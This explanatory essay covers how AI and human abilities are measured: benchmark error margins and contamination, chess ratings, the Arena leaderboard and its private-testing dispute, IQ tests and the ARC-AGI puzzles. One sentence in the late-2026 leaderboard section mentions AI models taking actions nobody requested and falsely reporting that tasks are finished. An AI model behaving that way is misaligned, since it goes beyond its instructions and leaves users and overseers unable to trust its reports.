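An AI benchmark is also a sample, and the same formula gives its margin of error. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, has 2,500 questions, so a model that scores 40% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that the questions were drawn randomly and independently from a larger body of questions, which is rarely true of benchmarks. Benchmark makers often collect whatever experts send in, or write several versions of one problem. If a benchmark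 of 544 questions has four versions of each problem, and a model always gets all four right or all four wrong, the benchmark gives only as much information as 136 questions, and the margin of error is twice what the formula gives for 544.

Contamination is the equivalent, for a language model, of a speller knowing the word list in advance. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, and this text may include a published benchmark and its answers, even if nobody intended it. As with Maya, the scores are most misleading when one model has seen more of the questions than another.

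The most direct check is to compare scores on public questions with scores on fresh or private ones of the same kind. Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, keeps a private set of questions for this purpose. The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard, and their difficulty can change. According to Scale Labs' page *Humanity's Last Exam*, the makers released an updated version in September 2026 that replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. The change keeps the test useful as models improve, but scores on the new version aren't directly comparable with earlier scores on the old one.

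Similarly, a tester can change the names, numbers or layout of problems and see whether the model still solves them. A lower score suggests that the model had learned the original wording, though the altered versions may be harder. Practice raises people's scores too, including on the puzzle tests that psychologists use, but few people can memorise thousands of questions word for word.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

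A benchmark score usually shows how many questions a model got right, but gives much less information about whether it would get them right again. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* by giving 18 AI models 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is shown a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers have published 112 of the questions and keep the other 432 private.

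The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on all four variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get four in a row right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The 85.8% is compatible with a very low error rate on single questions. The stricter score matters more when mistakes add up. If a model has an independent 97% chance of getting each step of a 23-step job right, and never catches its own mistakes, it will finish without an error only about half the time.

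Kelly and colleagues call this kind of consistency "reliability", but the word has a different meaning in psychometrics. A child who writes "recieve" every time would get a stable score on a repeated spelling test, which contributes to a high reliability coefficient, but would fail any test that requires consistently correct answers.

The scoring rule strongly affects how far apart the models appear. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a lenient score, which gives credit for success within four attempts. Across twelve representative models, the lenient score ranged from 98.5% to 100%, while the strict score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The test is saturated under the lenient rule, even though the best model passes about five times as many families as the weakest under the strict rule.

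These percentages don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the questions are not a random sample of easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. Some American schools once similarly chose their spelling words from those that pupils had already misspelled. Such a list is good for finding weaknesses, but a pupil's score on it will be lower than on ordinary words. The AI questions may also be harder for the models used to select them, and for closely related models, than for models from other companies.

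The failures were also uneven, with mistakes in visual perception making up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributes 31% of wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% to miscounting objects. Only 58% of the questions (316 of 544) include images, so the models did worse on pictures than on text. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. A single total for "easy questions" therefore depends on how many pictures the test makers include.

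The private questions protect the test from contamination, but comparing scores on the private and public questions would reveal little about whether a top model had memorised the public answers. If the model would get 95% of the questions right without memorising any, memorising every public answer can add only 5 points. The margin of error for the difference between scores on the 112 public and 432 private questions is about 4.5 points, and larger once we allow for the similar questions within families. The strict score leaves more room for a difference to show.

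### Spelling a word and counting its letters

Language models became known for writing "strawberry" correctly but then saying that it contained two r's, when it has three.

Before text enters the model, software cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with a number. "Strawberry" might become three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model receives three numbers and no separate letters. To write the word correctly, it only has to produce those tokens in the right order, which it has learned from the word's many appearances in its training text. To count the r's, it needs to have learned that the first token contains one and the last contains two, and then add them. The training text seldom states such facts directly, so the model has to learn them from places where people spell words out.

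Models that reason in writing before they answer can avoid the problem by writing the word one letter at a time, which usually gives each letter its own token, and then counting. This has made the mistake much less common for ordinary words. The "strawberry" question is now a poor test because people have discussed it so widely that a model may have learned the answer. A tester would do better to use a rare or invented word and ask about several letters.

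A person who can spell "strawberry" and count to three can also count its r's, so a teacher who has given a spelling test doesn't need to give a letter-counting test as well. That inference depends on how people read and write, and it fails for a system that processes words in pieces larger than single letters. This is one reason to doubt that a test designed for people measures the same thing when a machine takes it.

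## Chess: measuring strength by who beats whom

In chess, opponents take the place of test questions. One player may spend a season beating beginners while another loses to grandmasters, so the percentage of games they win is a poor guide to who is stronger. A rating system has to estimate all the players' strengths together from the results of their games with each other.

### From results to ratings

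The usual starting point is a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each player a positive number, called a strength, and assumes that the odds in any game equal the ratio of the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose Anna's strength is 6, Ben's is 2 and Carl's is 1. Leaving draws aside, Anna should win three games against Ben for every one she loses, and Ben should win two against Carl for every one he loses. The model then predicts that Anna will win six games against Carl for every one she loses, or about 86% of them, even if they have never played each other. Their games could prove this prediction wrong, so the model does more than summarise past results.

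Strengths would run from 1 to many millions between a beginner and a world champion. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, designed a more convenient scale, which FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted in 1970. In the common modern version, every 400 rating points multiply a player's strength by ten. A lead of D points therefore means odds of 10^(D/400), and turning odds into a probability gives

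expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A 200-point lead predicts a score of about 76%, and a 400-point lead about 91%. With a 120-point lead, a player's predicted score is about twice the opponent's. The formula predicts a score rather than a chance of winning because a draw counts as half a point. A player could score 76% by winning 76 games out of 100 and losing 24, or by winning 52 and drawing 48.

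After a game, the system moves each rating towards the result:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K sets how fast ratings change. FIDE uses 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for the elite. Suppose a player rated 1600 beats one rated 1800, and K is 20 for both. The winner's expected score was 0.24, so the winner gains 20 × (1 − 0.24) = 15.2 points and the loser drops 15.2. If the favourite had won, the favourite would have gained only 4.8 points and the other player would have lost 4.8. If the ratings are right, each player's gains and losses cancel out over many games.

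The expected-score formula has the same form as the simplest item response model, with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty. One unit of ability in that model equals about 174 Elo points. A player rated 174 points above an opponent has an expected score of 73%, the same as the chance that a pupil whose ability is one unit above a word's difficulty will spell it correctly.

Elo ratings have no true zero. FIDE could add 1,000 points to everybody's rating without changing any predictions, so Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 doesn't make him twice as strong as a club player rated 1441. Bradley–Terry strengths have a true zero, since a player of strength 0 would lose every game, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any opponent. They therefore form a ratio scale of winning odds, on which Carlsen at his peak was about 4,000 times as strong as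 the club player.

That ratio applies only to single games. If Anna wins 60% of her games against Ben, her odds are 1.5 to 1. If they play matches of 21 games, she will win about 83% of the matches, which is nearly 5 to 1. Her skill is the same, but the ratio of her strength to Ben's has more than tripled because the contest is longer.

The predicted score also depends on the choice of curve. FIDE's published table uses a bell curve instead of the formula above. The two agree closely for rating leads of up to 400 points. For a lead of 800, the formula gives the weaker player about one point in 100 games, and the bell curve gives about one in 430. Few people play enough games against such opponents to show which is right.

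### How far to trust a rating

There is little doubt that a chess rating is a valid measure of chess ability, because being good at chess is largely a matter of winning games, and the rating is based on game results. It can still be imprecise. After 100 games without draws against equally strong opponents whose ratings are well measured, the 95% margin of error is about 68 points either way. If half the games are drawn, it is about 48 points.

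The basic Elo system treats a rating based on five games the same as one based on five hundred. The Glicko system, invented by the statistician Mark Glickman in 1995, adds a second number for each player, the rating deviation, which works like a standard error. It shrinks as the player plays more games and grows while the player is inactive. Larger deviations pull the predicted score closer to 50%. For example, a well-measured player rated 200 points above a newcomer whose rating deviation is 350 has an expected score of about 68% instead of 76%. Results against that newcomer also move the established player's rating less.

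A player's rating can change even when their play doesn't. When two players have the same K, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so children who enter with low ratings and improve quickly take points from adults who are playing as well as ever. In March 2024 FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000, largely because low-rated players were doing better than the formula predicted. A player rated 1500 went up to 1700, and one rated 1900 to 1940. Their order stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 400 points to 240, and the stronger player's expected score fell from 91% to 80%.

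Chess ratings are comparable only among players who are connected by games, either directly or through shared opponents. If the members of two clubs play only within their own club, a rating of 1700 in one may represent much stronger play than 1700 in the other, and their games won't show the difference. The same problem arises when comparing ratings from different chess websites or different generations.

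In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Regan and Haworth rated players by their moves instead of their results. They had a chess engine, a program much stronger than any human, estimate how good each available move was in thousands of positions from tournament games. They then modelled how likely a player was to choose each move, given how much worse it was than the best one. One number in the model described how well a player noticed small differences between moves, and another described how well the player avoided large mistakes. Fitting the model to games between players with known Elo ratings allowed them to estimate a rating from a set of moves.

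They found that players with the same rating made moves of about the same quality in different decades, so there had been little or no rating inflation. The method can also estimate a rating from far fewer games, since one game contains dozens of moves. But a player may choose a slightly inferior move because it sets the opponent a difficult problem, and the engine will mark that move down even if it wins the game, whereas a rating based on results would not. Because Regan and Haworth calibrated their scale against Elo ratings, its units still represent winning odds.

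### When one number is not enough

A single rating per player can't describe a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. If each pair plays equally often, all three players get the same rating and the system wrongly predicts 50% for every game. If A and B play each other far more often than either plays C, the ratings put A first, C second and B last, purely because of the schedule.

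Cycles this strong are unusual in human chess, but programs can produce them. In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the best programs for the board game Go. It won more than half its games against KataGo playing at nearly superhuman strength, mostly by getting KataGo to end the game too early. Human amateurs easily beat this program, even though KataGo at that strength would beat almost any human.

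The best chess engines are also hard to rank because they rarely make a losing mistake from the normal starting position, so they draw most of their games against each other. An engine that wins two games in 100 and draws the other 98 scores 51%, a lead of only 7 rating points. Testers therefore start engine games from unbalanced positions and let each engine play both sides. This separates the engines better, but it measures how well they handle positions they might never reach on their own.

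If an engine wins all 1,000 games against a person, its best-fitting rating lead is infinite. If one of those games were a draw instead, the lead would be 1,320 points. The engine is certainly better, but the estimated gap depends almost entirely on very rare draws or losses.

### Chess and intelligence

People often take chess skill as a sign of high intelligence. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues tested this in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (2016), a meta-analysis of 19 studies with nearly 1,800 participants. Chess skill correlated .24 with reasoning on unfamiliar problems, .22 with acquired knowledge, .25 with short-term memory and .24 with mental speed. It correlated more strongly with numerical ability (.35) than with verbal ability (.19) or the ability to picture shapes and space (.13).

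The average correlation of .24 is about as large as the one between intelligence and reaction speed. Someone two standard deviations above average at chess would, on average, have an IQ only about 7 points above the mean.

The link was stronger among weaker and younger players. The correlation between reasoning and chess skill was .32 in groups without official ratings and .14 in groups with them. It was .32 among young people and .11 among adults. Some of this difference probably comes from selection. If the true correlation is .32 across players of every standard, and rated players vary half as much in chess strength, we should expect a correlation of about .17 among rated players, even if intelligence matters just as much for them. The reliability of sprint times falls for a similar reason when the runners in a squad are about equally fast.

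Studying only strong players can even reverse the relationship between intelligence and chess skill. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2007) studied 57 young players and found that intelligence was, if anything, negatively related to skill among the 23 strongest, because the more intelligent ones had practised less. A child can reach an elite group through talent or through practice, so the two may appear negatively related within that group. A weak correlation among experts is therefore poor evidence that intelligence doesn't help people learn chess.

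A machine can play chess well without having any broader ability. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining some 200 million positions a second, but it could do nothing else of interest. Today's engines are far stronger and just as narrow. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, used one learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

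People learn chess with the same memory and reasoning they use for schoolwork, which may be why the two abilities are correlated. A chess engine's code deals only with chess. A rating of 3500 shows that an engine will beat a grandmaster, but the correlation of .24 found in people is no basis for guessing what else the engine can do.

### Voting on AI answers

AI developers have borrowed the chess method for language models. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two models and votes for the better one before seeing the models' names. Because visitors keep asking new questions, a developer can't simply have a model memorise the answers.

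Arena first used Elo updates, then switched to a Bradley–Terry fit, which finds the ratings that make all the votes together most probable. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that ratings updated vote by vote never settle on the true value, while the fit to all the votes does, if a true value exists. It makes sense for recent games to count more in chess, because players improve and decline, but a language model normally stays the same after release, so an old vote is as informative as a new one.

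*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three requirements for the fit: the votes must be an unbiased sample of each model's performance, a chain of comparisons must link every model to every other, and the results must contain no cycles. Uneven numbers of votes can also cause problems. A study described in Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) fitted several rating systems to part of the voting data and checked the rankings against the rest. Glicko was the most consistent when some models had many more comparisons than others.

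The larger doubt is whether voters reward correct answers. A visitor who asks a medical question may not know which answer is correct, and may prefer the one that is longer, friendlier or better laid out. Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, including votes for answers with invented facts. The company sells its own human feedback to AI developers, so it has an interest in the result. Its figure is also suspiciously high, since two people choosing between answers at random would disagree about half the time. If typical votes were that uninformative, better models would not rise up the table.

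Arena tries to remove the effect of presentation with what it calls style control. When it fits the ratings, it includes terms for differences in length and formatting, and estimates from the votes how much each one helps an answer win. The adjusted ratings then predict which model would win if both answers were equally long and similarly formatted. The code is public in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. But the adjustment doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so if a model's answers are longer because they are more thorough, style control removes part of a real advantage.

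In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in Arena's rankings. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and the public could not download it. When Arena later tested the public version, it came 32nd.

### The best of many tries

The Maverick affair drew attention to private testing. Singh and colleagues studied two million votes on 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed variants on Arena between January and March 2025, before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10. A developer could compare the variants' scores, release the best variant and leave the other scores unpublished. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

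Submitting many variants of a model and reporting only the highest rating raises scores even if the variants are identical. Every rating contains some random error, and the highest of many ratings probably has an error that raised it. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

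Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer with many tries can exploit noise. The two sides disagree about how much this adds to a rating. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The two figures can't come from the same simulation, because more variants can only raise the expected maximum. Arena objected that the size of the gain depended on a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

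Arena's estimate is about what noise alone would produce. With 3,000 votes and no ties, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 identical models will be overrated by 2.25 standard errors on average, which is 14 points, or about 12 if a third of the votes are ties. A larger gain requires real differences in how much voters like the variants. In that case, the developer has found a better model for Arena's voters, as Arena argued, though not necessarily a better one for other purposes. Arena also pointed out that the part of the gain due to luck fades as new votes come in after release.

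The dispute over access to data was partly about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models had received only 8.9% of the data, and they counted models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7%. Arena answered that open models had received 40.9%, which is close to the two categories' combined 38.6%. There was less doubt that exposure was uneven. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the votes, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

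More data from Arena would help a developer tailor a model to its voters. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. Increasing the share from Arena raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but improved it little on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that human voters would prefer the new model. The researchers noted that ArenaHard scores correlate .986 with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models in general and might not hold for one trained specifically on this kind of question.

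Arena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity to test. In its first response, it stressed that it published only the released model's score. The programmer Simon Willison objected that developers could still choose the highest-scoring variant and hide the rest. In a fuller reply, Arena addressed the selection of variants and promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Under rules that Arena (2026) updated in April, a developer must also confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one it will release.

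### The leaderboard in late 2026

By November 2026 the leading models for text were almost level. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was 30th with 1482. With a 45-point gap, the first model should beat the thirtieth about 56% of the time. Only 11 points separated third place from tenth, so even a boost as small as Arena's own estimate for private testing could have moved a model up seven places.

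Gemini 4 Carbon's rating had a margin of error of 10 points, about what the chess formula gives for its 4,255 votes. IT之家 had reported the same rating a week earlier. This is weak evidence of reliability, because the model had 4,262 votes then, so nearly all the votes behind the two ratings must have been the same. A proper retest would use new votes.

The order also depended heavily on the task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth for text, one point behind the company's older Claude Opus 4.6, but first for both web development and longer jobs that models carry out as agents. In web development, 185 points separated first place from thirtieth, so the top model would be expected to beat the thirtieth 74% of the time. Fable 5.2 had 1822 points there and 1502 for text, but the scores come from separate pools, so they don't show that it is better at web development than at conversation.

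*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena had annualised revenue of $100 million from paid evaluations, and according to IT之家, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. Some of its customers are the developers it ranks, so outsiders have more reason to want its data and rules made public. Arena has also started to rank models on whether they take actions nobody requested or falsely report that they have finished a task. Visitors who judge only the finished answer could easily miss either fault.

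### Ten to one is not ten times as capable

If voters prefer model A to model B ten times out of eleven, A has a 400-point lead and ten times B's Bradley–Terry strength, but it isn't necessarily ten times as capable. Two sprinters might average 10.0 and 10.1 seconds over 100 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds from race to race. The faster one would win about 92% of their races, or odds of about 12 to 1, despite being only 1% faster. A model whose answers are always slightly better can win by a similar margin if voters notice the difference.

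The error can also go the other way. Suppose two models answer 90% of visitors' questions equally well, and voters choose between them at random. Only the stronger model can answer the other 10%, and it wins every vote on those. It will win 55% of the votes overall, which gives it a rating lead of just 35 points. If visitors started asking only the harder questions, its lead would become infinite, although neither model had changed.

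## Problem solving: pattern puzzles for people and for AI

A chess rating reflects both talent and years of study but doesn't show how much each contributed. To measure reasoning more directly, psychologists use problems that people have not practised. The best-known test of this kind is Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the British psychologist John Raven published in 1938. In the harder versions, each question is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing. The test taker works out how the figures change along the rows and down the columns, and picks the missing figure from eight options.

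### Finding the rules

Here is an invented puzzle of this kind, with the figures described in words:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| thin circle, 1 cross inside | thin square, 2 crosses | thin triangle, 3 crosses |
| thick triangle, 1 cross | thick circle, 2 crosses | thick square, 3 crosses |
| dashed square, 1 cross | dashed triangle, 2 crosses | ? |

The outline stays the same within a row, the number of crosses rises by one from left to right, and each row has one circle, one square and one triangle. The answer is therefore a dashed circle with three crosses. A typical wrong option would be a thick circle with three crosses, which fits two of the three rules.

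In *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990) found that five kinds of rule cover almost all the puzzles in Raven's advanced test. The puzzle above uses three of them. The fourth adds the first two figures in a row, or subtracts one from the other, to make the third. Under the fifth, a feature appears in only two of a row's three figures.

The researchers asked 12 students to think aloud while solving 34 puzzles, and tracked their eye movements. The students got between 2 and 20 puzzles wrong, averaging 10.5. They all worked in much the same way, comparing neighbouring figures in pairs and finding one rule at a time. The high scorers were better at finding abstract rules and at keeping track of more goals and partial results at once. The number of rules in a puzzle accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates between puzzles.

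Some puzzles are also hard because it is unclear which parts of the figures belong together. In one, the solver has to sort the parts by whether they are horizontal or vertical. But the rows contain rectangles, curves and straight lines, so people naturally look for a rule for each shape, and they have to abandon that idea before they can solve the puzzle.

To test how much keeping track matters, Carpenter and colleagues gave 45 students the Raven test and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. They taught everyone the same strategy for the disc puzzle beforehand, so the students didn't have to discover a rule, only remember where they were in the plan. Errors on the two tests correlated .77. This is high, since the researchers put the Raven test's own retest reliability at about the same level. If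 the disc puzzle was equally reliable, random error would have limited the correlation to about .77 even if both tests measured exactly the same ability. With only 45 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .62 to .87.

A reliability of .77 is moderate. It corresponds to a standard error of about 7 points on the IQ scale, and the .71 that Robison and colleagues found among Texas students corresponds to about 8. The test is therefore useful for comparing groups, but it often can't show which of two people with similar scores reasons better.

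### Practice and meaning

Psychologists call the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems fluid intelligence. A puzzle that tests reasoning in one person may test memory in someone who already knows similar puzzles. Average scores on Raven's test rose greatly over the twentieth century, so even people who have never seen the test may differ in how unfamiliar they find it.

People usually score higher on a test the second time they take it. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined 122 studies with 153,185 participants and found that scores rose up to the third test but not after it. Four meta-analyses, including this one, put the gain from the first test to the second at 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations, or about 3.5 to 6 IQ points. In a 2007 meta-analysis by Hausknecht and colleagues, the gain was larger when people took the identical test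 again and when they had coaching in between. These gains are averages, and the Texas students scored lower on the matrices the second time.

Practice can change the ranking, as it did in the spelling bee, because only some people have taken the test before and people differ in how much they gain from practice. Suppose two job applicants reason equally well, but one has already taken the test and gained a third of a standard deviation from it. On a test with a reliability of .77, that applicant will get the higher score about 69% of the time.

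Whether practice makes the scores less meaningful depends on why they rise. Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling (2019), in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, set out three explanations:

- If practice improves reasoning itself, the higher score is accurate and the test remains as valid as before.
- If people learn tricks that work only on this test, such as eliminating wrong options, the score becomes a worse measure of reasoning.
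- If people were nervous or confused by the instructions the first time, the second score is the better measure.

Researchers gave a matrix test seven times and measured how much anxiety lowered the scores. Scores rose most at the second sitting, when the effect of anxiety also fell substantially. They kept rising by smaller amounts up to the fourth sitting, but anxiety had biased only the first two, so something else must have caused the later gains. An employer who wants to treat applicants equally could give everybody a practice test first. This would reduce the effects of nerves and inexperience, but it would not remove the advantage of weeks of coaching in the five kinds of rule.

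### Giving IQ tests to machines

A programmer can prepare a computer for a test far more thoroughly than any tutor can prepare a person. In the 1960s Thomas Evans of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. Carpenter and colleagues wrote two programs for Raven's test. FAIRAVEN solved 23 of the 34 puzzles, about as many as the median student, and BETTERAVEN solved 32, as many as the best one. The researchers had built in the kinds of rule to look for and had described the figures to the programs in symbols. Nobody considered BETTERAVEN brilliant, because it could only solve such puzzles. The programs were useful as a theory of how people solve them.

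Language models are different because their developers did not write them to solve matrices. The website Tracking AI regularly tests them on an unpublished puzzle set and on a public test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. According to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored an IQ of 136 on the unpublished set in July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 130.

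The usual way to produce such a number is to find what share of people the model outscored, and then read off the IQ that a person at that point would have:

IQ = 100 + 15 × z

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the human average. A score of 136 means that z is 2.4, and about one person in 120 scores higher. The accuracy of the score depends on the human sample used to calculate it, and very few people in an ordinary sample score that high. On a short test, the six-point difference between GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 could also be the result of just a few questions.

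In *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, Jaš and Gams analysed Tracking AI's results up to September 2025. The best models then scored about 140 on the public test and 125 on the unpublished one, a gap of one standard deviation. Older models also did relatively well on the public test, which Jaš and Gams think may be due to contamination. However, one test may also be harder than the other. They extended the trend and projected a score of 140 on the unpublished test by June 2026, close to the 136 that followed. They also projected 170 on the public test by September 2026, but that test only gives scores from 85 to 145.

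An AI model can have a high overall IQ and still fail some kinds of puzzle. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Abdelkarim and colleagues in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*. They gave 18 models a 14-section IQ test from 1996. The largest models had overall scores of 111 to 131, but the top models averaged about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones. GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions and 53% of the numerical ones correctly. No model solved more than 20% of the missing-number puzzles, and every model scored zero at counting shapes hidden in overlapping patterns. A person with an overall score of 125 would almost certainly get some of those counting questions right.

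The paper came out in 2026, but two of the models it tested, GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, date from 2023, so its results are weak evidence about current models. The version of GPT-5.6 that worked from images scored 136 on Tracking AI's unpublished set, the same as the versions that worked from text, but on other tests models still make more mistakes with pictures than with words.

Bing Chat also had three modes, which ran on the same model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode scored up to 132, and the balanced mode did worst. A person's IQ score can also depend on the instructions they get, but a model's operator can rewrite the model's instructions at any time. A model's IQ score therefore describes the model together with its settings.

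### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that most AI benchmarks measure skill at a task when they should measure intelligence. Developers can raise a system's skill almost without limit by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. A chess engine, for example, is very skilled, but its skill reflects the intelligence of its programmers or the millions of games it has played. Chollet defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks".

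If one system solves a new kind of puzzle after three examples and another needs a million to do equally well, they end up with the same skill, but the first is more intelligent on Chollet's definition. His formula gives a higher score for handling tasks that differ greatly from anything the system has met, and divides by the built-in knowledge and experience the system needed. Nobody can calculate the result exactly, because the formula depends on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and there is no general method for finding that length.

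Chollet's practical substitute was a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to remove every shape except the largest and paint that one the colour of the square in the corner. The test taker then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, cell by cell. Unlike Raven's test, ARC-AGI-1 has no options to choose from, so blind guessing almost never works.

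Each task has its own rule and assumes only basic knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is and how to count. Chollet intended this to make preparation less useful. But an ARC score is the percentage of tasks solved, which is a measure of skill. If a system has had a lot of practice on similar tasks, its score does not indicate how efficiently it learns.

### Three versions and their human standards

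Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop later set up ARC Prize, a foundation that runs contests and publishes new versions of the test. Each version has used a different basis for comparing AI systems with people.

ARC-AGI-1 had no large human study at first. In 2024, LeGris and colleagues gave the 800 public tasks to 1,729 people online. On average, people solved 76% of the easier half and 64% of the harder half.

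For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the foundation tested more than 400 people and kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved, so it could describe the test as 100% solvable by humans. The average participant got about 60% of the tasks right. Both figures can be true because if nine people each have a 60% chance of solving a task, there is a 99.6% chance that at least two of them will solve it. A model that scores 80% is below the "human" standard of 100% but well above the average participant. The participants may also have been more able than their scores suggest, because they had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, so they could earn more by skipping the hard ones.

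ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. The foundation tested 458 people, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a person playing for the first time, so this version comes closer to measuring efficiency. The foundation first compared models with an unusually efficient player and later with the median player, which made a high score easier to get without any change in the models.

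ARC Prize calculates that median for each level using only the people who completed that level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points.

### How each version fell

ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for about five years. During its 2024 contest, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). That December, OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5%, at about $4,500 per task. A year later, GPT-5.2 reached a similar level for about $12 per task, largely because it made fewer parallel attempts.

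The second and third versions fell faster. In spring 2026, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 were both below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The following scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model and month (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
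| Claude Opus 5, July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6, September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2, November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

By late November, ARC-AGI-1 could no longer separate the best models, since ten entries had scored exactly 98.5%. The top scores on ARC-AGI-2 were nearly as close. GPT-6.2 led Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 95.8% to 94.2%, a difference of two tasks out of 120.

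If most levels are about equally hard, a modest improvement in ability can be enough to raise a score from 7.8% to nearly 100%, so the jump in two months does not mean that GPT-6 was about thirteen times as capable as GPT-5.6. Some of the jump also came from the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and carries out its moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, while a "provider adapter" also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no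 leading model had got past the first level under that harness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

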